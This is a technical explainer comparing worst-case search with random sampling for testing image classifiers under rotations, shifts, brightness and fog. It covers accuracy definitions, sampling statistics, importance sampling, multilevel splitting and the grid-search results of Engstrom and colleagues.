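# Searching for the worst case versus random sampling when testing image models under natural transformations

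## What is being tested: transformations, parameters and kinds of worst case

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". Its developers usually report its accuracy, the share of test pictures it labels correctly, on unaltered pictures. In use, the camera may tilt or shift, the light may brighten, or fog may form. Robustness testing under natural transformations simulates such changes by computer. The tester alters pictures with known labels, keeping the object recognisable, and counts how often the classifier still labels them correctly.

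Testers choose the alterations in three main ways: they apply a few preset strengths to every picture, draw the strength at random, or search for a strength at which the model fails. These methods can give very different results. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated and shifted the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. One standard network scored 93% on the untouched photographs, 61% under random changes and 3% under a search. The last two scores differ because random sampling estimates average accuracy over the allowed changes, while a search estimates accuracy under the worst change for each photograph.

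### Transformed images

Call the original image $x$, its correct label $y$ and the classifier $f$, so that $f(x)=y$ means a correct answer. A transformation $T$ turns $x$ into a new image $T(x;\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the transformation parameters, the numbers that set how the image changes. Rotation plus translation has three of them: an angle $\varphi$, a horizontal shift $\delta u$ and a vertical shift $\delta v$. Engstrom and colleagues measure positions from the centre of the image and move the pixel at $(u,v)$ to

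$$\begin{bmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} u \\ v \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{bmatrix}.$$

The matrix rotates the image about its centre, and the added shift then slides it. With an angle of 30° and a shift of 24 pixels along the first axis, a pixel at (100, 0) moves to about (110.6, 50).

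Since 110.6 is not a whole number of pixels, the software has to blend neighbouring values. The move also leaves empty space at the edges, which Engstrom and colleagues fill with black. Other researchers use a cyclic shift, in which the columns that leave on one side reappear on the other. No camera does this, and Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, instead slide a window across a slightly larger photograph, so that new scenery enters at one edge as old scenery leaves at the other. They tested a network whose design guarantees the same output under cyclic shifts. For about one image in ten, sliding the window by one pixel still changed which other picture the network matched most closely to it. Whether a network is "robust to translation" therefore depends partly on how the edges are filled.

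Brightness needs only one parameter. In the simplest form, the tester adds a constant $b$ to every pixel value and clips values outside the allowed range. Fog needs a density $d$, which sets how heavily a whitish haze covers the image, but the haze also has a shape. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) generates a new random shape for each image. A foggy image is therefore $T(x;d,z)$, where $z$ is the random pattern, and two versions of the same image with equal density can differ in how hard they are to classify.

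### The range and the operating distribution

The parameter range, $\Theta$, is the set of parameter values that a test allows. Engstrom and colleagues allow rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of roughly 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on their smallest images and 24 on their largest. They keep the range small so that the altered picture still looks like the original to a person.

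This requires $y$ to stay the correct label everywhere in $\Theta$. Where it does not, the tester penalizes the classifier for answers that may well be right. Searching for failures makes the problem much worse, because the search favors parameter values where $y$ is no longer correct. Suppose that, for every image, $y$ is wrong at 2% of the allowed parameter values. A test with uniformly random parameters loses at most about two percentage points of accuracy to them, but an exhaustive search over the same range can reduce even a perfect classifier's measured accuracy to zero.

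Even simple transformations can change the correct label of a digit image. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a paper on training classifiers, excludes rotation for a set of digit images because a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, and excludes sideways shifts because an 8 pushed half out of the frame looks like a 3. With photographs, the usual problem is that a large shift moves the object completely out of view, which *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) lists as unsafe.

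The safe range can also differ from one image to the next. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) limits random shifts of handwritten digits to 2 pixels because a longer shift would cut into some of them, although a digit with wide margins could move further. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that brightening a picture makes the object easier to see if the picture is dark but harder to see if it is already bright. They therefore define the range by visible degradation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and set its limit by testing people. About 2,000 participants saw original and altered pictures for 200 milliseconds each and judged whether each one showed a car. The range ends where their accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals. For artificial frost, that point was 0.84 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs,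 and 0.61 on the much coarser CIFAR-10 images. Such a threshold is expensive to obtain and holds only for its own task and image collection, but it is based on measurement rather than the tester's own judgement.

The range sets which values may occur, and the operating distribution describes how often each one occurs where the system is used. A camera bolted to a gatepost might sit within 2° of level nearly all the time and reach 30° only after a vehicle has hit the post. Reliability engineers call the general version of this distribution an operational profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) states explicitly that classifiers need a distribution of deployment inputs and that autonomous vehicles need probabilities for their scenarios, not just a list of them. In *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, Zhao, Huang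 and colleagues (2021) criticise searches that ignore the profile, because the testing effort is likely to go to failures that are unrealistic or very rare in operation.

In practice, testers often have no measured distribution and pick a convenient one. Hu and colleagues use a uniform distribution, which is sensible for covering a range but presumably doesn't match how frost is distributed on most roads. Under a December 2025 draft standard from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), developers should make this choice explicit by describing the type, variability and intensity of the expected disturbances and justifying the description.

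### Three accuracies

Take one parameter value and apply it to every image. The accuracy at that value is

$$a(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x;\theta))=y\}\big],$$

where the term in brackets is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is the average over images. With $P$ for the distribution of the parameters, the three accuracies are

$$A_{\text{avg}}=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\,[a(\theta)],$$

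$$A_{\text{single}}=\min_{\theta\in\Theta} a(\theta),$$

$$A_{\text{worst}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x;\theta))=y\}\Big].$$

Accuracy under a transformation can be measured in three ways. The first is average-case accuracy. The second is accuracy at the worst single setting, the parameter value that lowers accuracy most when applied to every image. The third is worst-case accuracy, which uses the worst value for each image separately, so an image counts as correct only if the classifier gets it right at every value in the range.

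They must fall in that order. Any image that counts towards $A_{\text{worst}}$ is classified correctly at every $\theta$ in $\Theta$, so it also counts towards $a(\theta)$ at the most damaging $\theta$. Hence $A_{\text{worst}}\le A_{\text{single}}$. An average is never lower than the smallest value in it, so $A_{\text{single}}\le A_{\text{avg}}$ as long as $P$ puts all its weight inside $\Theta$.

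A small example makes the differences visible. Four images, A to D, go through a classifier at five angles.

| Image | −30° | −15° | 0° | 15° | 30° | Share of angles failed | Right at all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | 0% | yes |
| B | right | right | right | right | wrong | 20% | no |
| C | wrong | right | right | right | right | 20% | no |
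| D | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 40% | no |
| Accuracy at this angle | 75% | 75% | 100% | 75% | 75% | | |

The classifier is right in 16 of the 20 cells, so average accuracy with equally likely angles is 80%. Accuracy is at least 75% at every angle. But the classifier is right at all five angles only for image A, so worst-case accuracy is 25%.

The second column from the right holds the failure fraction $p(x)$, the probability that the classifier gets image $x$ wrong when its parameters come from the stated distribution. Average-case accuracy is one minus the mean of $p(x)$. Worst-case accuracy over these five angles depends only on whether $p(x)$ is zero for each image, so an image that failed at four angles would lower it exactly as much as B, which fails at one. The operating distribution doesn't affect it either. If the camera sits level 80% of the time and takes each of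 the other angles 5% of the time, average accuracy rises from 80% to 95%, while the 75% and the 25% do not change.

How far accuracy at the worst single setting exceeds worst-case accuracy depends on whether the images fail at the same settings. If B, C and D had all failed only at 30°, both figures would be 25%. If instead each of 100 images failed at only one of 100 parameter values, and no two failed at the same value, average accuracy and accuracy at the worst single setting would both be 99%, but worst-case accuracy would be zero.

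Published formulas do not always distinguish between these. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common definition of adversarial robustness with the minimum outside the probability, which, taken literally, means the worst single disturbance applied to all images. Shifman and Weiss put the minimum inside the average over images, and note that the result is by definition lower than the figure for random shifts. Unlike the formulas above, theirs compare the prediction on the shifted image with the prediction on the unshifted one and ignore the correct label. A classifier that gave the same wrong answer before and after every shift would therefore get a perfect score.

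### Fixed levels, random draws and search

With fixed severity levels, the tester chooses a few parameter values in advance, often five, applies each to every image and usually averages the results. ImageNet-C, the benchmark of Hendrycks and Dietterich, works this way. The method takes little computation and is repeatable, but it covers only the chosen values and weights them equally even if some are more common in use. Even one level can expose a weakness. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) applied the same one-pixel shift to every image, stressing that they did not search for a shift that would fool the network, and found that predictions changed up to 30% of the time.

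Random sampling draws the parameters from a distribution, separately for each image, and measures the fraction of correct answers. This fraction estimates average-case accuracy for that distribution, and it reflects accuracy in operation only to the extent that the distribution resembles the one found there. In the table, random sampling would mean picking one angle per row at random, which gives 80% accuracy on average over many repetitions.

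Search tries several parameter values on each image and counts the image as failed if any of them produces a wrong answer. Exhaustive grid search tries every point on a fine grid. Worst-of-k draws $k$ random values and keeps the one on which the model does worst. Guided search uses earlier results to choose which values to try next. Each evaluation of the model on one altered image is a query, and the number of queries allowed in a test is its search budget. A search that stops before covering the range can miss failures and so overestimate worst-case accuracy.

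People use "grid" to mean both a set of severity levels and an exhaustive search, which can be confusing. The table above is a grid in either sense. A tester who treats the five angles as severity levels averages the bottom row and reports 80%, while one who treats them as an exhaustive search checks each row for a failure and reports 25%. Both run the same 20 queries on the same model and differ only in whether they average over the settings or take the minimum for each image. A serious search would also use a much finer grid, because image A might fail at 7°, an angle neither tester tried.

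Search of this kind is practical because there are so few parameters. In most research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, the attacker can change every pixel slightly. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 numbers, and even two options for each would make $2^{268{,}203}$ possible images, so attackers have to follow the slope of the model's error instead of trying everything. Rotation and translation together have only three parameters. Engstrom and colleagues use 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, which makes 775 combinations per image, few enough to try them all. This advantage shrinks quickly as parameters are added. With ten values each, three parameters make a thousand combinations and six make a million.

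Engstrom and colleagues credit *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) with the first observation that small rotations and shifts fool neural networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. *Manitest* measures the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's prediction. It searches a regular grid of parameters, in steps of half a pixel, 9° and 0.1 in scale, working outward from the unaltered image until the prediction changes. It measures distance by how much the picture's appearance changes along the way, so shifts in pixels and rotations in degrees can be compared. The classifier's invariance score is the average of these smallest distances over many images. Two classifiers of handwritten digits with error rates of 0.7% and 0.8% had scores of 1.7 and 2.1 for translations, a difference in invariance that their error rates did not reveal. On CIFAR-10, when an image's smallest distance was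 average or below, the altered picture was hardly distinguishable from the original.

Worst-case accuracy differs from average distance, but it can be calculated from the same per-image distances. If the range is every transformation within some distance $r$ of the original, worst-case accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right to begin with and whose smallest prediction-changing distance exceeds $r$. The computation Manitest requires grows exponentially with the number of parameters, and Fawzi and Frossard aim it at families of transformations with about six parameters or fewer.

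## Random sampling and the average-case estimate

To estimate average-case accuracy by random sampling, the tester repeatedly draws an image, draws its transformation parameters from a distribution $P$, and checks the classifier's answer. If the classifier gets $K$ of $N$ queries wrong, the estimated failure rate is $K/N$. This estimate means little without a sensible choice of $P$ and a valid interval around $K/N$.

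Researchers call the single-image version of this quantity probabilistic robustness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for random noise added to an image's pixels. For a transformation with parameters $\theta$, their definition becomes

$$PR(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim P}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x;\theta))=y\}\big]=1-p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the failure fraction from the previous section. They read it as a long-run frequency: the share of correct answers in an endless series of independent draws. Their formula compares each answer with the correct label $y$, although their explanation talks about the prediction staying unchanged.

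### How the distribution changes the answer

If a tester draws angles uniformly between −30° and 30°, a classifier that gets every picture right up to 20° of tilt and every picture wrong beyond that will fail on a third of the queries. If the camera instead stays within 2° of level 99% of the time, and takes any angle in the range with equal probability during the remaining 1%, the same classifier will fail on only 0.33%.

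Recording the parameters with each result lets the tester reweight the results to fit another distribution without new queries. But only one uniform draw in 15 falls within 2° of level, so an estimate reweighted toward such small angles would depend mostly on a small part of the data.

If the operating distribution is unknown, the tester can at least try several. ISO's draft standard gives the example of testing one part of the test set with Gaussian noise and another with uniform noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) proposes a conservative estimator of the risk for when the distribution is unknown.

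For fog, $P$ has to cover the random pattern as well as the density. A tester who reuses one fog pattern for the whole test set will not know how much the result depends on that pattern.

### Several draws on one image

A tester with 1,000 queries could test 1,000 images once each or 100 images ten times each. Both plans produce 1,000 results, but in the second plan, the ten results for each image all depend on that image. If the classifier can't recognise a blurry photo of a dog at any angle, ten failures on that photo are evidence of only one hard image.

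With $n$ images and $m$ independent draws on each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_x[p(x)]}{n}+\frac{\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{nm}.$$

Extra draws per image reduce only the variance term with $nm$ in the denominator. Suppose 20% of images always fail and 80% never do. Then $p(x)(1-p(x))$ is zero for every image, so repeated draws do not reduce the standard error. The variance of $p(x)$ is $0.2\times0.8=0.16$. With 1,000 images and one draw each, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.16/1000}$, or about 1.3 percentage points. With 100 images and ten draws each, it is $\sqrt{0.16/100}$, or 4 percentage points.

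If instead every image fails at 20% of its angles, images don't differ in difficulty and both plans give 1.3 points. Real image collections presumably lie in between. For a population with equal shares of images like A to D in the previous section's table, which fail at 0%, 20%, 20% and 40% of their angles, the plan with 100 images gives about 1.8 points.

So for a fixed number of queries, one draw on each of as many images as possible is never worse for estimating the population average. A tester who runs out of labelled pictures can still add draws, but should then compute one failure fraction per image and take the standard deviation of those $n$ fractions divided by $\sqrt{n}$ as the standard error. (If the claim is only about the pictures in the test set, and not about the population they came from, the variation between images drops out and repeated draws are fully useful. That is a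 much narrower claim.)

The same problem can arise in reverse when a tester draws one angle and applies it to a whole batch of images, perhaps to save time. The test then covers many images but only one angle.

### Intervals, and what a clean run supports

When each image gets one independent draw, the number of failures $K$ follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval, also known as the Clopper–Pearson interval, runs from $p_L$ to $p_U$, the solutions of

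$$\sum_{j=K}^{N}\binom{N}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{N-j}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{K}\binom{N}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{N-j}=0.025.$$

$p_L$ is the failure rate at which $K$ or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and $p_U$ is the rate at which $K$ or fewer would. For 200 failures in 1,000 draws, the exact interval is 17.6% to 22.6%, almost the same as the usual rough formula of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives. For 3 failures in 1,000, the exact interval is 0.06% to 0.87%, but the rough formula gives −0.04% to 0.64%, with an impossible negative lower limit and an upper limit that is too low.

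A run with no failures at all still leaves room for a positive failure rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of $N$ clean draws is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the one-sided 95% upper bound

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

Hence 300 clean draws support a failure rate below about 1%, and a claim of less than one in a million needs about three million clean draws. (The two-sided interval above is slightly more demanding and gives about $3.7/N$.)

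This bound requires independent draws. Ten draws on each of thirty images also make 300 queries, but if some images always fail and the others never do, 300 queries without a failure amount to only 30 observations and support only an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate. If all 300 draws come from a single image, they bound $p(x)$ for that image but not the failure rate across the rest of the population.

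The tester must also fix $N$ before sampling. Someone who checks the results after every hundred queries and stops when the interval looks good will report intervals that miss the true rate more than 5% of the time. *PRoA* (2022), which covers parameterized perturbations, avoids this problem by using an inequality that remains valid when the stopping point depends on the results. Its test has three possible outcomes: the model has the required robustness, it doesn't, or the sample is inconclusive. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) also uses hypothesis tests to give statistical guarantees, and warns that the approximations common in this field can miss critical failures and overestimate robustness.

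Estimating a small failure rate $p$ takes many more draws than bounding it. With $N$ draws, the standard error relative to $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so a relative standard error of 10% needs around $100/p$ draws. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is ten million draws. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this number prohibitive even for a single image classifier.

A sample that is much too small can also appear adequate. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the tester draws 100,000 samples, there is a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and the estimated rate and its estimated standard error will then both be zero. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on testing autonomous vehicles, describes such underestimates as dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

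None of this is a problem for the results on rotation and translation so far. Under random changes, the standard CIFAR-10 network of Engstrom and colleagues was wrong 39% of the time, and testing 10,000 images with one random change each would estimate such a rate with a standard error of about half a percentage point. Special methods for rare failures become useful when the classifier is very good or when harmful conditions are rare in the operating distribution.

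### Importance sampling

If failures happen mostly at extreme angles, the tester can draw extreme angles more often than they occur in use and then correct for it. Let $Q$ be the distribution that the tester actually draws from. Each failure counts not as 1 but as the ratio of the two probabilities:

$$\hat p_Q=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(T(x_i;\theta_i))\neq y_i\}\,\frac{P(\theta_i)}{Q(\theta_i)},\qquad \theta_i\sim Q.$$

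For continuous parameters, $P$ and $Q$ in this ratio are densities. The estimate is correct on average if $Q$ can produce every parameter value at which a failure is possible under $P$.

Suppose that tilts beyond 20° make up one in a thousand draws under $P$, and that the classifier fails on half of the pictures there and on none elsewhere. The true failure rate is 0.05%, and a tester who takes 1,000 ordinary draws would see no failure about 60% of the time. If the tester instead takes half of the draws from tilts beyond 20° and half from the rest, keeping the relative frequencies within each part unchanged, each failure gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. The classifier fails on around 250 of the 1,000 draws, so the estimate is $250\times0.002/1000$, or 0.05%, with a standard error of about 5.5% of that value. Ordinary sampling would need roughly 670,000 draws to match this precision.

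This works because the tester guessed correctly where the failures are. A bad guess can give a worse estimate than ordinary sampling. Suppose the tester takes only one draw in a thousand from tilts below 20°, so that each of these draws now has a weight of $0.999/0.001=999$. If the classifier does sometimes fail on a nearly level picture, most runs of 1,000 draws will not contain such a failure and will underestimate the failure rate, while a run that contains one will give an estimate of about 100%.

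A standard precaution is the defensive mixture, in which a fixed share $\lambda$ of the draws comes from $P$. No weight can then exceed $1/\lambda$, so taking 10% of the draws from $P$ limits every weight to 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses such a mixture when applying importance sampling to tests of language models, and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does the same for control systems.

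*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* also gives the $Q$ with the lowest variance, which is proportional to $P(\theta)$ times the probability of failure at $\theta$. For one image and a deterministic classifier, this means drawing only from the failures. Every weight then equals $p(x)$, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But constructing this $Q$ requires knowing $p(x)$, which is what the tester wants to estimate. The cross-entropy method approximates this $Q$ in rounds. In each round, the tester draws from the current $Q$, checks which draws fail and shifts $Q$ towards them.

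Adaptive methods of this kind learn from failures, and the first ones are hard to find. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that these methods don't work well when the only signal is pass or fail. Tit and Furon (2024), in *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, use adversarial attacks to find the vulnerable regions and then sample around them. They acknowledge that the result depends on how effective the attack is, and that the method can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

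More generally, importance sampling is difficult when there are many parameters. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) considers a small network with two layers of 20 neurons and a handwritten digit with random noise added. A good $Q$ would have to cover the most likely point of each part of the failure region, and even for this network the number of such points is "huge". In suitable cases, importance sampling can still greatly reduce the sample size. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* needed a sample 43 times smaller than ordinary sampling did. Rotation and translation have only three parameters, an angle and two shifts, so importance sampling should suit them better than pixel noise. It is less clear whether it suits fog, whose random pattern may involve as many random numbers as the image has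 pixels.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting doesn't need to know in advance where the failures are. It does need a score for how close the classifier is to failing. A common choice is the margin

$$s(\theta)=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y,$$

where $z_i$ is the classifier's internal score for label $i$ on the transformed image. The margin is negative while the correct label leads and reaches zero when a wrong label catches up. With increasing levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$, the failure fraction becomes a product of larger probabilities:

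$$p(x)=\Pr(s\ge 0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\mid s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each multiply to one in a million. The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw, say, 10,000 parameter settings from $P$ for one image, query the classifier on each and sort them by margin.
2. Set the first level so that the worst 10% of the settings lie above it, and discard the rest.
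3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 settings again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps. Refuse any step that would bring the margin back below the level, and accept the others at rates that preserve the distribution $P$ above the level.
5. Sort the new settings, raise the level and repeat. When the level reaches zero, multiply the fractions that survived at each stage.

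Step 4 matters most because without it, the 10,000 settings would be copies of 1,000, and after a few rounds nearly all of them would come from a few of the original draws. Engineers use a closely related method, called subset simulation, to calculate the reliability of buildings. According to Wang and colleagues, it estimates a probability of one in 100,000 with about 100,000 samples, while ordinary sampling needs ten million.

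*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied splitting to neural networks. If an image cannot fail, the level never reaches zero and the procedure would run forever, so they added a rule that stops it and reports zero once the running estimate falls below a chosen $P_{\min}$. A reported zero therefore does not prove that failures are impossible, although a positive estimate is backed by actual failures that the procedure found.

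The first test used a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide, together with 500 properties that formal verification had already settled. The network violates 172 of them on at least one input and never violates the other 328. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Ordinary sampling with ten billion draws per property missed the 8 rarest violations and took about 3 minutes per property, while splitting typically took 3 seconds.

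In their image tests, Webb and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of single photographs or handwritten digits. Their estimates agreed closely with those from ordinary sampling wherever failures were common enough for ordinary sampling to measure, including on a network with about two million parameters. This accuracy requires many queries. In the collision test, they moved each of 10,000 samples 1,000 times between levels, for a total of ten million queries per level. They also found that discarding a smaller share of the samples at each stage introduced a bias, and that the larger CIFAR-10 images needed more moves than handwritten digits.

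In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) reduce the number of queries by testing only whether the failure probability is above or below a critical value $p_c$. Their variant keeps as few as two samples, and at each step it replaces the one with the lowest margin with a new sample that has a higher margin. If no failure turns up within a set number of replacements, the image passes. They choose this number so that an image whose failure probability exceeds $p_c$ passes with probability at most $\alpha$. For $p_c=10^{-30}$ and $\alpha=1\%$, the limit is 167 replacements, each of which takes a few dozen queries in practice. The number of queries grows with $\log(1/p_c)$, rather than with $1/p_c$ as in ordinary sampling.

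| Test by Tit and colleagues | Critical probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 225 checks of aircraft collision-avoidance networks | $10^{-50}$ | passed all 107 cases that an exact verifier proved safe, but also 9 of the 112 it found unsafe |
| Handwritten digits, pixel noise up to 0.1 | $10^{-35}$ | passed 85% of images; an incomplete proof method certified 22% |
| 100 ImageNet images, two networks, three noise sizes | $10^{-15}$ | passed 50% to 81% of images with about 1,000 to 1,500 queries each |

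Ten repetitions gave exactly the same decisions, including the 9 wrong passes, so agreement between runs does not show that a pass is right. Tit and colleagues attribute the errors to $p_c$ being too high, meaning that unsafe inputs exist but are rarer than $10^{-50}$. For the handwritten digits, the share of images for which no allowed noise can cause an error is between 22% and 85%, and neither method can narrow that range. Tit and colleagues' guarantee on $\alpha$ holds strictly only as the number of random moves per replacement approaches infinity, and they used 20 to 40.

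ISO's draft standard cites both papers. It requires developers to set the critical probability before the test and justify it based on the task and use case. It also notes that these methods are not sound, meaning that they can pass a network that fails in some cases.

Extremely small probabilities for single images are weak evidence about the population. If 100 randomly chosen images had all passed at $p_c=10^{-15}$, up to 3% of the population could still not pass, by the zero-failure bound. Splitting reduces the number of draws needed per image, but not the number of images.

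### Later estimators

Webb et al. and Tit et al. treat the network as a black box. Both groups suggest that gradients, which show how the margin changes with the input, would make the random moves more efficient. Tit, Furon and Rousset followed this up for classifiers in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses gradient-based moves inside multilevel splitting for language models.

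Wang and colleagues change the score instead. They train a second network to represent images in a way that separates failures from successes, and measure closeness to failure in that representation. On 100 images of handwritten digits under random perturbation, a million ordinary random samples per image gave an average failure probability of 0.40%. Their method matched this almost exactly, while standard subset simulation gave 0.96% because its threshold misclassified harmless samples as failures.

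The comparison is less impressive than it looks because a failure that occurs with probability 0.4% is not rare, and about 25,000 ordinary draws would estimate that probability to within 10%. The method also needs examples of failures to build its score, and a tester doesn't yet have examples of truly rare ones. Its theoretical guarantee limits how far the estimate can exceed the true failure probability, but for a safety claim the dangerous error is an underestimate.

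### Failures that the levels do not lead to

Splitting relies on the margin rising gradually towards a failure. An image's margin might instead get closer to zero as the tilt approaches 30° in either direction, without reaching zero, while the classifier fails only in a band 0.01° wide near 7°, where the margin jumps up from a safe value. If angles are drawn uniformly between −30° and 30°, the failure fraction is 0.01/60, or about one in 6,000.

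There is an 85% chance that none of the 1,000 initial samples falls in the band. If none does, the first level keeps the samples near the ends of the range, and each later level pushes them further outwards, away from the failure. Eventually the estimate falls below $P_{\min}$ and the tester reports zero. Ordinary sampling would have been better here, since 20,000 draws have a 96% chance of finding the band.

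Running more samples at the first stage and allowing some large random steps both help, but neither gives a guarantee, because the tester can't tell from the results whether such a band exists. Wang and colleagues list disconnected failure regions among the reasons a good score is hard to design by hand. With three parameters, a tester can at least plot the margin over the range for a few images and see how smooth it is, which is impossible for noise on thousands of pixels. Neither Webb and colleagues nor Tit and colleagues tested rotation, brightness or weather, so their experiments don't show how often such bands occur under those transformations.

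Webb and colleagues say their measure suits failures that arise by chance but may be the wrong one against an adversary, who needs only one failure, however improbable. An extreme example is an image on which the model fails at exactly 7° and at no other angle. Under any continuous distribution of angles, the image's failure fraction is zero and random draws will never find the failure, yet the image still counts as failed in worst-case accuracy.

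## Worst-of-k and exhaustive grid search for rotations and translations

When failures take up some share of the parameter range, a tester can look for them by trying many random transformations on each image (worst-of-k search) or every transformation on a grid (grid search). Engstrom and colleagues ran both searches, along with a gradient-based one, on the same networks.

### Ten draws, 200 gradient steps and 775 grid points

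The experiments used three standard networks: a small one for MNIST (handwritten digits) and two larger ones for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The parameter range and 775-point grid are those described earlier. The grid's angles are 2° apart, and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart for ImageNet.

The gradient search started from a random setting and took 200 steps, each 1% of the parameter range, in the direction that increased the network's loss (the error measure that training is meant to reduce). Worst-of-10 sampled ten settings uniformly at random for each image.

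| Standard network | Untransformed | One random draw | Gradient search | Worst-of-10 | Grid, 775 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

The worst of ten random draws lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the gradient search lowered accuracy slightly less than a single random draw, even though the search starts from one. Presumably Engstrom and colleagues scored only the setting where each search ended, and some searches started at a setting the model misclassified but ended at one it classified correctly.

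A weak search can make a network seem more robust than it is. Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on randomly rotated and shifted images. Its accuracy was 66.0% on untransformed images and 66.1% under the gradient search, so a tester using only that search would have concluded that rotations and shifts did not reduce its accuracy. Grid search reduced it to 32.9%.

Searching over shifts and rotations separately also misses many failures. The MNIST network's accuracy was 89.8% under a grid search over shifts alone and 71.0% under one over rotations alone. Together, these two searches found failures on at most 39% of the digits, while the combined grid found failures on 74%. At least 35% of the digits therefore fail only under a combined rotation and shift.

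The grid differs from worst-of-10 both in how it chooses transformations and in how many it tries, since it used 77 times as many queries. Engstrom and colleagues report worst-of-k results only for $k=10$, so their results don't show how much of the remaining gap 775 random draws would have closed.

### Why following the gradient fails

The gradient shows which small change in angle or shift would raise the loss fastest. A search that follows it climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and stays there. If the loss at that peak is low enough that the classifier is still correct, the search misses any failures elsewhere in the range.

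Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the rotation angle and the sideways shift for a few random images from each dataset. The plots show many low peaks. Those for the digit images have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient is close to zero and barely guides the search.

They also marked the angles at which ImageNet networks misclassified each of 50 random pictures. For many pictures, these angles fall into separate ranges, with correct classifications in between. A network that is right at 4° and 8° can therefore be wrong at 6°, so a tester can't just check the two ends of the range.

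Gradient search is the standard way to find worst-case pixel noise, and it works well. Earlier experiments found that the loss peaks for pixel noise tend to be about equally high, so it hardly matters which one the search reaches. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that low peaks are such an obstacle for rotations and translations because there are so few parameters. One plausible reason is that a search over hundreds of thousands of pixel values can usually find some direction that still raises the loss, while a search over one angle and two shifts soon runs out of directions.

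Restarting the gradient search from several random points would help. But ten restarts include ten random draws, so most of the benefit might come from the starting points. The 2,000 gradient steps would also take far more computation than the ten queries of worst-of-10. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) confirmed on their own networks that a grid finds more failures than gradient search (*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*).

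### Lost corners and filled edges

Rotating a square picture pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves black wedges behind, so the networks might be failing because part of the picture is missing. To check this, Engstrom and colleagues added a black border before each transformation, wide enough that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the bordered pictures. Accuracy still fell sharply, so missing content can't be the main cause. The CIFAR-10 network fell from 91.8% to 70.2% under one random transformation, 25.5% under worst-of-10 and 6.6% under grid search. The ImageNet network fell from 73.6% to 46.6%, 29.5% and 15.4%, and all four figures are lower than without the border.

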